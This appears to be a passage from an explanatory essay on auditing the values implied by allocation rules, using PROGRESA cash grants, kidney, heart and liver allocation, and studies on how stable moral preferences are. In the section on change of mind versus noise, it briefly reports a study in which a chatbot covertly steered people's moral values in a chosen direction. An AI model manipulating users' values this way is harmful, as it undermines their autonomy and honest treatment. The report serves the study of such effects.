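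The researchers then analysed the ranking of 7,767 households that had both a young child and a child of school age. Other things equal, indigenous households ranked 60.6 log points higher (a coefficient of 0.606). Once the model allowed for how much each household gained, the implied weight on being indigenous was −0.174 on a log scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.225 to −0.042. The ranking therefore fits best if a gain to an indigenous household counts for 84 per cent of the same gain to another household. Indigenous households ranked high because they benefited more, despite a slightly lower weight, although the first coefficient alone would suggest that the programme favoured them.

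Poorer, larger and less educated households did have higher weights even after the model allowed for their gains. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), in which the same three researchers explain the work to a wider audience, points out that anyone who accused the programme of ethnic favouritism would have been looking at only half of the evidence.

The outcome weights are harder to interpret. The researchers set a at 1, and the weight on the logarithm of consumption came out at 6.07. On average, they attribute about 55 per cent of the value of a grant to simply providing it, 45 per cent to its effect on consumption and less than 1 per cent to health and schooling. The programme may still have valued children's health. A family that receives cash can already spend it as it likes best, so moving a peso from one use to another makes almost no difference to its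 own welfare. A positive weight on consumption therefore means that the programme valued it more than the families themselves did. Economists call this paternalism, and the researchers strongly reject the hypothesis that the programme was free of it. VoxDev's article suggests that officials may have worried about parents spending too little on their children.

### Comparing the ranking with residents' answers

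In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 residents of Mexico about who should get such grants. They used price lists, in which a person chooses repeatedly between money for one household and a changing amount for another. The weight is calculated from the point at which the person switches. Someone who thinks 100 pesos for an indigenous household is as good as 107 for a non-indigenous one has a weight of 1.07 on being indigenous, or a logarithm of about 0.07. The median answer was close to this.

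The table also includes the poverty score that the government introduced in 2003, when it expanded the programme. A positive number means that a household counts for more if it has more of the characteristic.

| Welfare weight (logarithm) | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra household member | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
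| Each year of the head's age | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Residents gave indigenous households a slightly higher weight than others, while the 1999 score implied a lower one. One sentence in the 2025 paper reads as if the programme favoured indigenous households more than residents did, but the paper's table shows the opposite. VoxDev's article agrees with the table and describes the difference as a mismatch the government could correct.

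The 2003 score almost exactly matched residents' values twenty years later on indigenous status and income, but not on education. Two scores are too few to tell whether the government's priorities changed or the estimates are unstable. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) notes that separate estimates for each period can swing widely even when each one is well defined.

Björkegren and colleagues describe the values behind the 1999 score as similar to those of residents. But when they calculated the ranking that residents' weights would produce, the coefficient on indigenous households rose from 0.606 to 2.289. The coefficient on large households fell from 0.116 to −0.009, eliminating their priority.

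A small difference in weights can change a ranking a lot if many households have similar gains. Suppose an indigenous household would gain 3. That gain counts as 2.52 at the programme's implied weight and 3.20 at the residents' weight. Switching to the residents' weight therefore moves the household ahead of every other household with a gain between 2.52 and 3.20.

The average results hardly change. Under the residents' weights, consumption would be about 1.4 per cent higher, and each child would miss 0.162 days of school instead of 0.169. VoxDev's article calls the two policies quite close for this reason. That is a fair description of the averages, but a family could qualify under one ranking and not the other. An auditor who compares two rules needs to report how many people would qualify under only one of them, as well as how the totals would change.

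The figure of 2.289 is also less reliable than it looks. The survey didn't measure how consistent people's choices were, so it couldn't determine how large residents' outcome weights were in the model's units. The researchers rescaled the weights until their average size matched the programme's, so the absolute values of the three weights add up to 6.60 in both cases. Only the proportions between the weights are evidence of what residents value. For residents, a missed school day matters as much as a change of 0.25 in log consumption, compared with 0.08 for the programme. But the ranking also depends on the total, which determines how much the outcomes count against the fixed value of giving the grant, so a different scale could have produced a different ranking.

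The comparison is also between an actual ranking, with its irregularities, and one computed from a formula. If the computed ranking follows its formula exactly, its coefficients will tend to be larger for that reason alone. A better benchmark would be a ranking computed from the programme's own implied weights.

### How firm is the minus sign?

The finding that the programme gave indigenous households a lower weight depends on several modelling choices. The main model uses the logarithm of consumption, so a gain of 10 per cent counts the same for a poor family as for a richer one. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos, the weight turned positive. It also turned positive when they used only the yes-or-no eligibility decision instead of the full ranking.

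The same happened when they imposed outcome weights instead of estimating them. With the weight on consumption set at 1 instead of 6.07, the effect on consumption makes up about an eighth of a typical grant's value instead of nearly half. Indigenous households' larger gains then explain much less of their high rank, and the model attributes the rest to favour. So the sign depends on the weight the programme gave consumption, which the auditor has to infer from the same ranking.

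The results also changed between versions of the study. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021), in *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, found a higher implied weight on indigenous households than on others, enough to move indigenous households up 13.3 percentiles on average. Their 2022 version, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, found a weight on indigenous households 11.7 per cent lower than on others. The versions differed in several ways, including the mathematical form of the welfare weights and the household characteristics that could affect them.

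The residents' answers changed too. The researchers' 2021 survey of 315 people gave a median weight on indigenous households of about −0.06, with a margin of error that included zero. Applying those answers would have cut the priority of indigenous households by more than half, whereas applying the 2023 answers would have raised it. A minister who commissioned the audit in 2022 and again in 2025 would have received opposite advice.

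A more robust conclusion from the 2025 paper is that models that include effects on consumption generally give indigenous households a much lower weight than their rank suggests, whether or not it falls below zero. Their high rank is therefore not evidence that the programme strongly favoured them, but these results don't establish that it discriminated against them either. An auditor who published only the main model would have encouraged readers to conclude that it did.

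### What an auditor has to assume

The method needs characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not its welfare weight. Economists call this requirement an *exclusion restriction*. Without it, an auditor could set every outcome weight to zero and attribute the whole ranking to welfare weights, and the data could not rule this out. In the example of G and H, the range narrowed only because households in the same group had different gains.

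For PROGRESA, the researchers assume that officials didn't care about the finer details of who lived in a household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or of men over 55, which helped to predict the gains. This assumption may cause a problem because the poverty score itself used household structure to identify the poor, even though few officials would value a child's welfare differently because of the number of uncles in the house. If some of these details raised a household's score directly, that effect may appear in the model's estimates as concern for the gains that go with them. Björkegren and colleagues tried other sets of characteristics and report that almost all of the results kept the same pattern, which is reassuring but can't rule out a problem that all the sets share.

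Unmeasured motives can mislead the auditor in a similar way. Officials might care only about need and judge it by signs that are missing from the data. If needy families also spend more of the grant on food, the model will make it look as if the officials prize food consumption. The researchers raise this possibility, and it affects the main result because the weight of 6.07 on consumption brings the weight on indigenous households below zero. If part of that 6.07 reflects concern for need, the weight on indigenous households may not be negative.

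Officials can also make mistakes, which the model treats as random, but an agency may misjudge the same group every time. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, notes that the usual methods fit weights to reproduce the observed decisions, so they learn compromise weights when those decisions fall short of the best available. Kitaoka instead looks for weights whose best decisions beat the observed ones on every component. This can help an agency improve its rule, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the existing rule favours, because the new weights belong to a better rule.

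Someone also has to estimate the gains. Mexico could do so because it had randomised the start of the programme. A transplant network is unlikely to assign hearts by lottery, so it would have to rely on predictions from past records. Even in Mexico, families shared some of the money with neighbours, and the trial could measure this only on average. If grants to indigenous households helped neighbours more than grants to other households did, the ranking may have served a purpose that the model left out. The formula also assumes that every household costs the same to serve, which was nearly true in the Mexican sample but would be false for many medical treatments.

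The comparison with residents has its own weakness, because 24 years separate the 1999 score from the 2023 survey. A mismatch could mean officials ignored the public or the public changed its mind. The survey also covered residents of Mexico in general, while the ranking covered families with children in poor villages. To learn whether a rule fits the values of its time, an agency would have to run the survey while writing the rule.

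A defender of PROGRESA could object that nobody decided to count indigenous families' gains at 84 per cent, since officials built the score to predict poverty and the weight is a by-product. Björkegren and colleagues accept that implied values can differ from what policymakers wanted, for instance because policymakers were wrong about who would benefit, and they present the audit as a chance to correct the rule. That seems right, because implied values describe the priorities that families faced, even though they are poor evidence of what officials intended.

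### Learning how a decision-maker treats inequality

The formula for PROGRESA values each grant separately and adds up the values. It can give poor families a higher weight, but it can't account for how evenly the benefits are spread. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer a concern for evenness from past decisions.

They use a family of formulas called power means. Each formula raises every person's benefit to a power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and at p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is based on the product of the benefits. As p falls, the people with the least count for more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person counts.

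Suppose a decision-maker must choose between giving two people benefits of 4 and 1 or giving them 2 each. The unequal option scores 2.5 at p = 1 and 1.6 at p = −1, while the equal option scores 2 at every p. The two options tie at p = 0, so the choice shows whether the decision-maker's p is above or below zero. Another pair that ties at a different p narrows the range, just as a well-chosen question about two organ candidates narrows the range for the weight on years of life.

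Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if everyone's weight in the formula is known, the number of past choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. If the weights are also unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people, so a whole country would require a very large number of choices. They tested the method with value functions that Lee and colleagues had learned from 18 people connected with the Pittsburgh food charity, but simulated the decisions using values of p they had picked themselves. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a known answer, but does not measure how the charity itself treats inequality. The estimates of p also varied more when the true value was negative, where concern for the worst-off is strongest.

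The method takes each person's benefit from each decision as given. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for a welfare office because estimating those benefits took a trial in 506 villages.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that use behaviour to estimate both what a value means in a particular setting and how much weight a person gives it. The paper tests them only in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing a route through a road network. In the second, the values tended to rise and fall together, which made a person's weights harder to learn. The paper also repeats the warning that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, which applies to every method of this kind.

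### A short test that any aligned rule must pass

An auditor often only needs to know whether a rule makes the choices that a given set of values requires, which can take far fewer questions than finding out exactly which values the rule reflects. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) developed such a test for robots in *Value Alignment Verification* and compared it to a driving test. The examiner prepares a few cases once and can then use them on any robot.

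In their definition, a robot is aligned with a person if its behaviour is the best possible according to that person's values. They assume that both the person's values and the robot's are weighted sums of the same features. Each case in which one option is better than another, by the person's weights, then gives an inequality:

(robot's weights) · (features of the better option − features of the worse option) > 0

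The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding up the results. A robot whose weights satisfy all the inequalities is aligned. Many inequalities follow from others, so a computer can remove the redundant ones, and the rest form the test.

The organ example works the same way. Suppose the examiner's weight on years of life is 0.55. The examiner puts candidate A before B, and a rule agrees only if its weight is above 0.5. The examiner also puts C before D, but this requires only a weight above 0.29, so it adds no further constraint. In a third pair, E would gain 4 more years than F, but F has waited 6 years longer. By the examiner's weights F wins, by 2.7 to 2.2, and a rule agrees only if its weight is below 0.6. If these three pairs were the only cases that could arise, asking a rule about the first and third would be enough to prove that it decides all of them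 correctly. A rule with a weight of 0.52 would pass, and should, because it makes the same decisions as the examiner.

Brown and colleagues found that two questions were enough to verify any rational robot in a simple simulated world. In a driving simulation with an artificial person, one test classified every robot correctly with six questions, which the computer had selected from 100 answers. In a small pilot with real people's answers, the test was 72 per cent accurate.

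The proof depends on two conditions that an allocation audit may not meet. One is that the robot is rational, meaning it always does what is best by some fixed set of weights. Without this, an examiner cannot infer from two correct answers how the robot would decide a third case. For example, a rule might rank A before B and F before E but also contain a clause that puts everyone over 65 last. The current US heart rule, with its 68 tiers, is not a weighted sum, so an examiner would have to test it far more widely.

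An examiner who can only watch what a robot does cannot prove exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it faces the same case. An auditor who can read the formula, or run it on invented patients, is in a stronger position than one who can only study past allocations.

The other condition is that the examiner's values are known. When they aren't, Brown and colleagues first ask the person to compare options and then build the test from the answers, so any mistake in the answers carries over into the test. They reduce this risk by leaving out questions where the two options are nearly equal in value. People in the kidney study contradicted themselves most often on such questions, so the remaining test is more reliable, but it no longer checks how the rule decides between closely matched candidates.

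## The case that stated values are too unsteady to check against

Sceptics see people's inconsistency on close cases as a sign of a larger problem, because an auditor who compares a rule with people's values needs those values to be stable. If someone gives the organ to candidate A on Monday and to candidate B on Thursday, a rule that picks A matches their choice only on Monday, although the rule hasn't changed.

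Even someone who answers carefully and cares a great deal about both years of life and time spent waiting may have no settled exchange rate between them. A learned rule needs one, so the researcher's questions may create a rate the person didn't have before. Psychologists call this preference construction, and Keswani and colleagues mention it as one possible reason why answers change.

### Asking the same thing for two weeks

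Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, were the first to measure this for kidney allocation. They showed people 60 pairs of invented patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients swapped between left and right and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers chose three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. For each repeated pair they calculated response stability, the share of times a person gave their most frequent answer, which can't fall below 50 per cent.

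The results cover the people who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions, 19 in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent on the easy pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent on the contested pairs. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited 5 years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited 3 years. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The first patient was chosen in 52.9 per cent of answers. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated.

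Slips and haste don't seem to explain this. In the second study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds otherwise. Consistency did depend on how close a person's scores for the two patients were, as Keswani and colleagues also found.

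Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. This gap understates how much more people resemble themselves than others, because the models of a single person each came from one session, while the models of different people drew on all of their sessions and so contained less estimation error. The researchers gauged this error with artificial respondents who always followed one strict rule, and found that their session models agreed 88.6 per cent of the time. So of the roughly 20 points of disagreement within a person, around 11 may come from fitting a model to too few answers and around 9 from the person.

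The larger follow-up by Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and were most consistent when seven of a patient's eight features favoured the same choice. Models fitted to separate sessions also tended to be less similar when the sessions were further apart in time, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

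The follow-up then compared the 153 people who fell in the less steady half on both measures with the 147 in the steadier half on both. With a separate neural network for each person, the unsteady group's error rate was 16 percentage points higher. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for everyone. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since no prediction can match answers that contradict each other. But for the unsteady group, models trained on one session also usually did worse the further ahead they had to predict. Constant noise would have left the error rate flat, so either these people's priorities changed or their answers became noisier over time.

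All of these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Surgeons or people on a waiting list might be steadier because they have thought about the choice for years, or less steady because their own situation keeps changing.

### How much accuracy is possible

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a pair 86 per cent of the time. A fixed model always makes the same prediction for that pair, so the best it can do is predict the usual answer and be right 86 per cent of the time.

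A person's previous answer predicts their next one less well than their usual answer does. If they give their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, and their answers are independent, two answers to the same question will match about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² for both being the usual answer, plus 0.14² for both being the unusual one). A model that scores 80 per cent on such pairs therefore predicts the person better than their last answer does.

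The 76 per cent figure applies to someone whose stability is exactly 86 per cent, but people differ. If half of a group never waver and the other half give their usual answer 72 per cent of the time, the average stability is still 86 per cent, but two answers from the same person to the same question match 80 per cent of the time on average. Stability varied about this much in the second study. Measured stability is also slightly too high, because whichever answer a person gives more often counts as their usual one. Someone who decided between the same pair six times by flipping a coin would have a measured stability of 66 per cent on average.

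An auditor can allow for the ceiling. Let s be a person's stability, and let q be the share of pairs on which a function predicts the person's usual answer. Its expected score is then

qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

With s at 0.86, a perfect function scores 86 per cent and a function with q = 0.9 scores about 79 per cent. The functions in the heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues scored about 76 per cent, which would imply a q of about 0.86 at the same s, but without repeated questions nobody knows what s was for choices between outcome profiles. The correction is also too generous if a function makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong prediction lowers its score only slightly.

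This weakens the sceptics' argument but doesn't refute it. Unsteady answers pull every function's score towards 50 per cent, but the better function still scores higher. In the example its lead shrinks from 10 points to about 7, and an auditor who puts the same questions to both functions needs about twice as many to detect it than if the answers were steady. As s approaches 0.5 the lead disappears, and then more questions don't help. This is most likely on close pairs, which an auditor needs to estimate a person's weights precisely.

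### Steady people whom a weighted sum gets wrong

Predictions of people's answers can fail for reasons other than wavering. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews that show how people arrive at their answers. Twenty members of the US public imagined serving on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then talked through three pairs of patients, two of them from the contested pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had used.

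Many participants first simplified the problem by dropping facts they thought irrelevant, then ignoring small differences, such as a two-year difference in time on the waiting list. Some then decided by the one fact they cared about most, and others gave each patient points. When asked to compare their reasoning with five descriptions, many chose the one about giving each factor a weight, but they could say only which weights were larger, not how large they were.

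A weighted sum can reproduce the points and the order of importance. It misses other parts:

- Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise rescaled a feature. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger of dialysis increased.
- The importance of one fact could depend on another. Two people counted dependent children only if the children, or the patient, were young.
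- A fact could matter more because the others were close. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second for this reason.

Suppose one person gives a patient 10 points for having any dependents and nothing extra for having more than one. If patients have 0, 1 or 2 dependents, the best-fitting linear formula adds 5 points per dependent. The person then compares a patient who has one dependent with a patient who has none but has some other advantage worth 7 points. The person chooses the patient with the dependent, by 10 to 7, but the formula scores that patient lower, by 5 to 7. The formula would be wrong about this comparison every day for a month even if the person gave the same answer each time.

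Repeated questions can therefore help identify the cause of a poor score. If a function is already about as accurate as the person's stability permits, a better formula can improve it only slightly. If it is much less accurate than that, the formula may have the wrong form. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fitted models with thresholds and interactions to kidney allocation choices. For one decision-maker, the model counted extra decades of life only when the patient had no dependents, and it gave far more weight to the step from none to one dependent than to the step from one to two. These models described the reasoning better "without sacrificing predictive accuracy", so accuracy alone may not show which formula is closer to how a person thinks.

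Four of the 20 people interviewed also changed their views while they were talking. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then found while comparing two patients that it did, as a sign of how good life after the transplant would be. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. People who have to guess at missing facts may guess differently next time, so their answers may change even if their values don't.

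### A change of mind or noise

The participant who reconsidered the ability to work had changed their mind for a reason they could state. Noise is a change the person wouldn't defend, because it came from tiredness, mood or the order of the items on the screen. An auditor should use the later answer when someone has changed their mind, but average all the answers when the differences are noise, since that gives the best estimate.

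Choices alone don't show whether a person has changed their mind or is answering at random. Suppose someone answers A, A, A, B, B, B over six sessions. A person who flips a coin each time is as likely to produce that sequence as any other. A longer series with the same pattern would make chance less plausible, but it wouldn't show why the person switched.

Keswani and colleagues found this problem in their data. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a rule should follow their later answers, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. The choices fit both explanations, and the researchers conclude that data on people's choices need to be supplemented with data on their reasons.

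A lasting change in someone's values isn't necessarily the result of their own reflection. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot talked with people about moral events they had rated. It was instructed to ask for their reasons and offer considerations favoring a chosen direction, without openly telling them to change their ratings. People moved by such a conversation could give steady answers afterwards and explain them sincerely. Whether those answers are a fair standard for a rule depends on who steered the conversation and whether the person knew, and we can't learn that by measuring how stable the answers are.

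### What has been tried

Repeating questions is the simplest remedy, and the timing of the repeats can separate some of the causes. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* asked people about their life values twice within minutes, when a real change was unlikely, so differences mostly reflected the method. Picking the best and worst items from a set proved more reliable than ranking. A kidney study could compare how well people's answers agree within one sitting and how well they agree a week apart. If agreement is 80 per cent in both cases, there is no sign that values changed during the week. If it falls to 70 per cent for the answers a week apart, something did change, although the reason would still be unknown. People may also remember an answer from ten minutes ago, which would make them look steadier than they are.

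Another remedy is to let people decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 15 kidney questions to two groups. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also say "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers (30 per cent). Of their remaining answers, 89 per cent favoured the more popular patient, compared with 83 per cent in the group that had to choose. If the groups were otherwise alike, undecided people who have to choose pick the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time. So their choices aren't random, but they don't express the same conviction as other people's choices.

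The same researchers describe two patients who differ only in that one has 3 drinks a week and the other has 4. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. The forced answers would score well on a stability test, and a rule learned from them would put the heavier drinner second every time, although most people didn't want the choice to depend on one drink. This is a problem for both the sceptics and their opponents, because steady answers can also be a poor standard.

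Recording indecision may make learning faster too. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people who sometimes felt torn or indifferent. When these people had to choose and did so in ways the learner didn't expect, the errors in their estimated weights reached 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible. The resulting decisions lost at most 2.6 per cent of what was at stake on average, but 17 to 39 per cent in the worst single case. In a further simulation, people could report that they were undecided. At one moderate level of indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a learner that received only forced choices. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the option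 to avoid effort.

Asking people for their reasons is the obvious way to tell a change of mind from noise, but the evidence for it is promising but thin. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested a structured conversation with nine people about whom a driverless car should spare. A model that used the conversation predicted 65 per cent of their judgements, against 53 per cent for a simpler system, but with so few people the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Stated reasons can also be inaccurate. Keswani and colleagues asked people to rate how much each feature had influenced them, and the people with the steadiest answers gave ratings that differed most from the fitted models. They apparently relied on a few features but reported using more.

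Reasons are more useful when people have had to defend them to others, which is the argument for deliberating first. *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation* studied a public discussion of who should get critical care in an extreme pandemic. Afterwards, 41 of 46 participants said their view of the criteria had changed at least somewhat, including 14 who said it had changed totally. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* traced changes in participants' views to particular arguments. Some had thought it unacceptable to consider costs when deciding which treatments to cover, but accepted it after discussing the limits of the budget. In *Valuing child and adolescent health*, some people wanted to revise their survey answers after a group discussion, and one explained that they hadn't given depression enough importance.

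Deliberation doesn't always have this effect. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* recorded how seven people valued health states before and after discussing them, and only 16 of 441 answers changed. Measurement may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to say that a discussion changed your perspective than to change a number. The subject was also different, and a small panel that meets repeatedly may have settled its disagreements early on.

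For an audit, it matters less how many people change their minds than whether their views are stable afterwards. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions before a deliberation, just after it, and again some weeks later. They would also need a comparison group. *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics* describes a citizens' jury on prostate cancer screening in which a control group attended the same information session but didn't deliberate. That design separates the effect of learning the facts from the effect of the discussion.

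### Steadier groups

A group's overall preferences can stay stable even when its members change their answers. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* repeated a question about which services participants would prefer. Only 57.9 per cent of the choices were the same the second time, but the overall share choosing each option hardly changed. In *Combining multicriteria decision analysis, ethics and health technology assessment*, a panel weighed the case for a growth hormone treatment and later repeated the exercise. Excluding one outlier, about half of the 120 individual weights were identical, and the panel's average verdict went from 1.23 to 1.20. Including that person cut the measured reliability almost in half, so a small panel is still vulnerable to an erratic member.

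*Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a study of how people value health gains for children and adults, argues that decision makers should care less about individual consistency than about whether repeating the whole study would produce the same findings. That is reasonable for a national organ rule, which has to use one set of weights for everybody. It is little help in auditing whether the rule represents a particular minority, because the auditor needs to know what its members think. Averaging also cancels only changes in different directions, so if a news story or a chatbot moves everyone's values the same way, the average moves too.

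Groups can also be almost evenly split. The 52.9 to 47.1 result for the contested pair is uncertain more because of who happened to take part than because people wavered. With 52 participants, the margin of error from sampling is more than 10 points either way. An auditor could say that the public is divided on that pair, but not which patient it prefers.

Broad priorities may last better than exact weights. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* questioned patients twice, three months apart. The two sets of estimated weights agreed only weakly, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But of the patients who gave pain relief at least half of the total importance the first time, 88 per cent still ranked it first or second. This is a lenient test, because it follows only people who began with one dominant concern. Still, it suggests that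 stated values may be steady enough for an audit to reject a heart allocation rule that puts travel distance above years of life, though not to settle whether years of life should have a weight of 0.37 or 0.33.

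## Whether people should judge individual cases, stated goals or results

What people say they value also depends on what researchers ask them to judge. Researchers can describe two patients and ask which should get the organ. They can state a goal, such as gaining the most years of life, and ask whether people agree with it. Or they can show the overall results of a rule, including how many patients would die waiting and which groups would get fewer organs. The kidney studies asked about individual cases, the public exercise behind the US lung weights asked about goals, and the heart study asked about results.

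Asking people to judge individual cases, stated goals or results can lead to different rules, even if they answer honestly and never change their minds. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of answer a rule should match.

### What people can say about a case

Judging individual cases is similar to making the allocation decision. When an organ becomes available, someone has to choose between patients, and most people can imagine making that choice without knowing transplant rates. A case can also include any fact about a patient, whereas an outcome profile covers only the results that researchers thought to list.

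The kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues is an early model of this approach. In their first survey, of 100 people, age came up 80 times as a fact that ought to count and 10 times as one that ought not. Habits such as drinking and drug use came up 53 times for and 5 against. Only 8 answers in favour concerned a patient's expected future, which included life expectancy and quality of life after surgery. (The researchers had used age as an example in the question, which probably raised its total.)

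In the comparisons that followed, people generally ranked a light drinker with skin cancer in remission above a heavy drinker who was otherwise healthy. Nobody could have expressed that view in the heart study, because none of its six outcomes concerns a patient's habits. Two rules could have identical outcome profiles even if only one put heavy drinkers last. People disagree about whether drinking should count, but an auditor who shows them only results won't learn their views on it.

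Judging cases also has a weakness, because people have to guess what will happen to each patient. Someone may rank the cancer patient lower because they expect the cancer to return, which is a forecast rather than a value. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets real priorities should have expert advice on such questions, and they don't recommend using their own weights in practice. When people judge outcome profiles instead, the researchers supply the forecasts.

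### How reasonable choices add up

Suppose 100 organs become available for 100 patients in a city and 100 in the countryside. Each city patient would gain 10 years of life and each rural patient 9. A respondent wants to gain as many years as possible but also dislikes a gap between the two areas. Their value function is

value = total years gained − 2 × (difference between the areas in number of transplants)

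When one organ is available for one patient from each area, the difference between the areas is 1 whoever gets it. The city patient scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the rural patient 9 − 2 = 7, so the respondent picks the city patient in every such pair. A rule learned from these answers gives all 100 organs to the city, which scores 1,000 − 200 = 800, while an even split would score 950. The rule agrees with every answer the respondent gave and would get a perfect score on held-out pairs, but the respondent would reject it on seeing its results.

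The respondent is being consistent, because they care about a pattern across many decisions and a single pair can't show it. Researchers could add the pattern to the case, for example by saying that the last nine organs all went to the city, but they would then be showing people results as well.

The kidney study contains a milder version of the problem. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 61.7 per cent of patients found a match whether or not the computer used the public's scores to break ties. But with the scores, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all the change affected pairs in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. These pairs are hard to match, so they compete for the few places available. Age and drinking made little difference for everyone else.

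Nobody asked the participants whether age and drinking should matter mainly for people in pairs with unlucky blood types, and we can't infer their view from their answers about pairs of patients. They might accept this, since a tie has to be broken somehow. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether the pattern counts for or against such priorities.

Supporters of outcome profiles argue that people can state the result they want and let a computer find the decisions that produce it. In the city example, however, an even split means passing over 50 city patients whom the respondent would have chosen in a direct comparison. The family of one of them could point to the respondent's own answers and ask why their relative had to wait. Supporters can correctly reply that no allocation satisfies every pairwise answer and also keeps the areas equal. People who approve of the result should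 therefore also see some of the individual decisions it requires.

### The UK liver scheme

A goal is easier to understand than a table of results and more general than a single case. But an allocation can depart far from a goal that sounds acceptable, as the UK's scheme for donated livers shows.

There were 584 adults on the active liver waiting list at the end of March 2025, according to British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and centres chose among their own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working group to compare other systems. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes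 the three goals that the health service considered:

- need, which puts the sickest patients first;
- utility, which puts first those who would live longest after a transplant;
- benefit, which puts first those who would gain the most extra life from one.

The health service chose benefit as the basis for allocating livers, and in March 2018 it began to offer them nationally by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score covers about half of donated livers. Transplant centres still allocate the other half, which come from donors whose hearts had stopped. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the expected effects as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

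For each patient, the computer uses 28 facts about donor and recipient to predict survival with and without this liver. The score is the difference between the two predictions, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Both predictions stop at five years, which turned out to matter a great deal.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The younger patient would gain 37 years over a lifetime and the older one 14. If the computer counts only the first five years, the younger patient gains 5 − 3 = 2 years and the older one 5 − 1 = 4, so the 65-year-old ranks first even though the stated goal favours the 30-year-old.

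Real predictions follow the same pattern. Modelling based on the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh compared people aged 25 to 49 with people aged 60 or over. The two groups were equally ill on standard measures. The score's formulas predicted a median survival without a transplant of 861 days for the younger group and 263 for the older one. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same for both groups, at 1,573 and 1,599 days. The median score was therefore 706 for younger patients and 1,317 for older ones.

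The figures with a transplant are so similar because most patients reach the five-year limit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* puts five-year survival after a first planned adult transplant at 83 per cent. The health service had chosen benefit over need, but Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that its score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, which is a measure of need.

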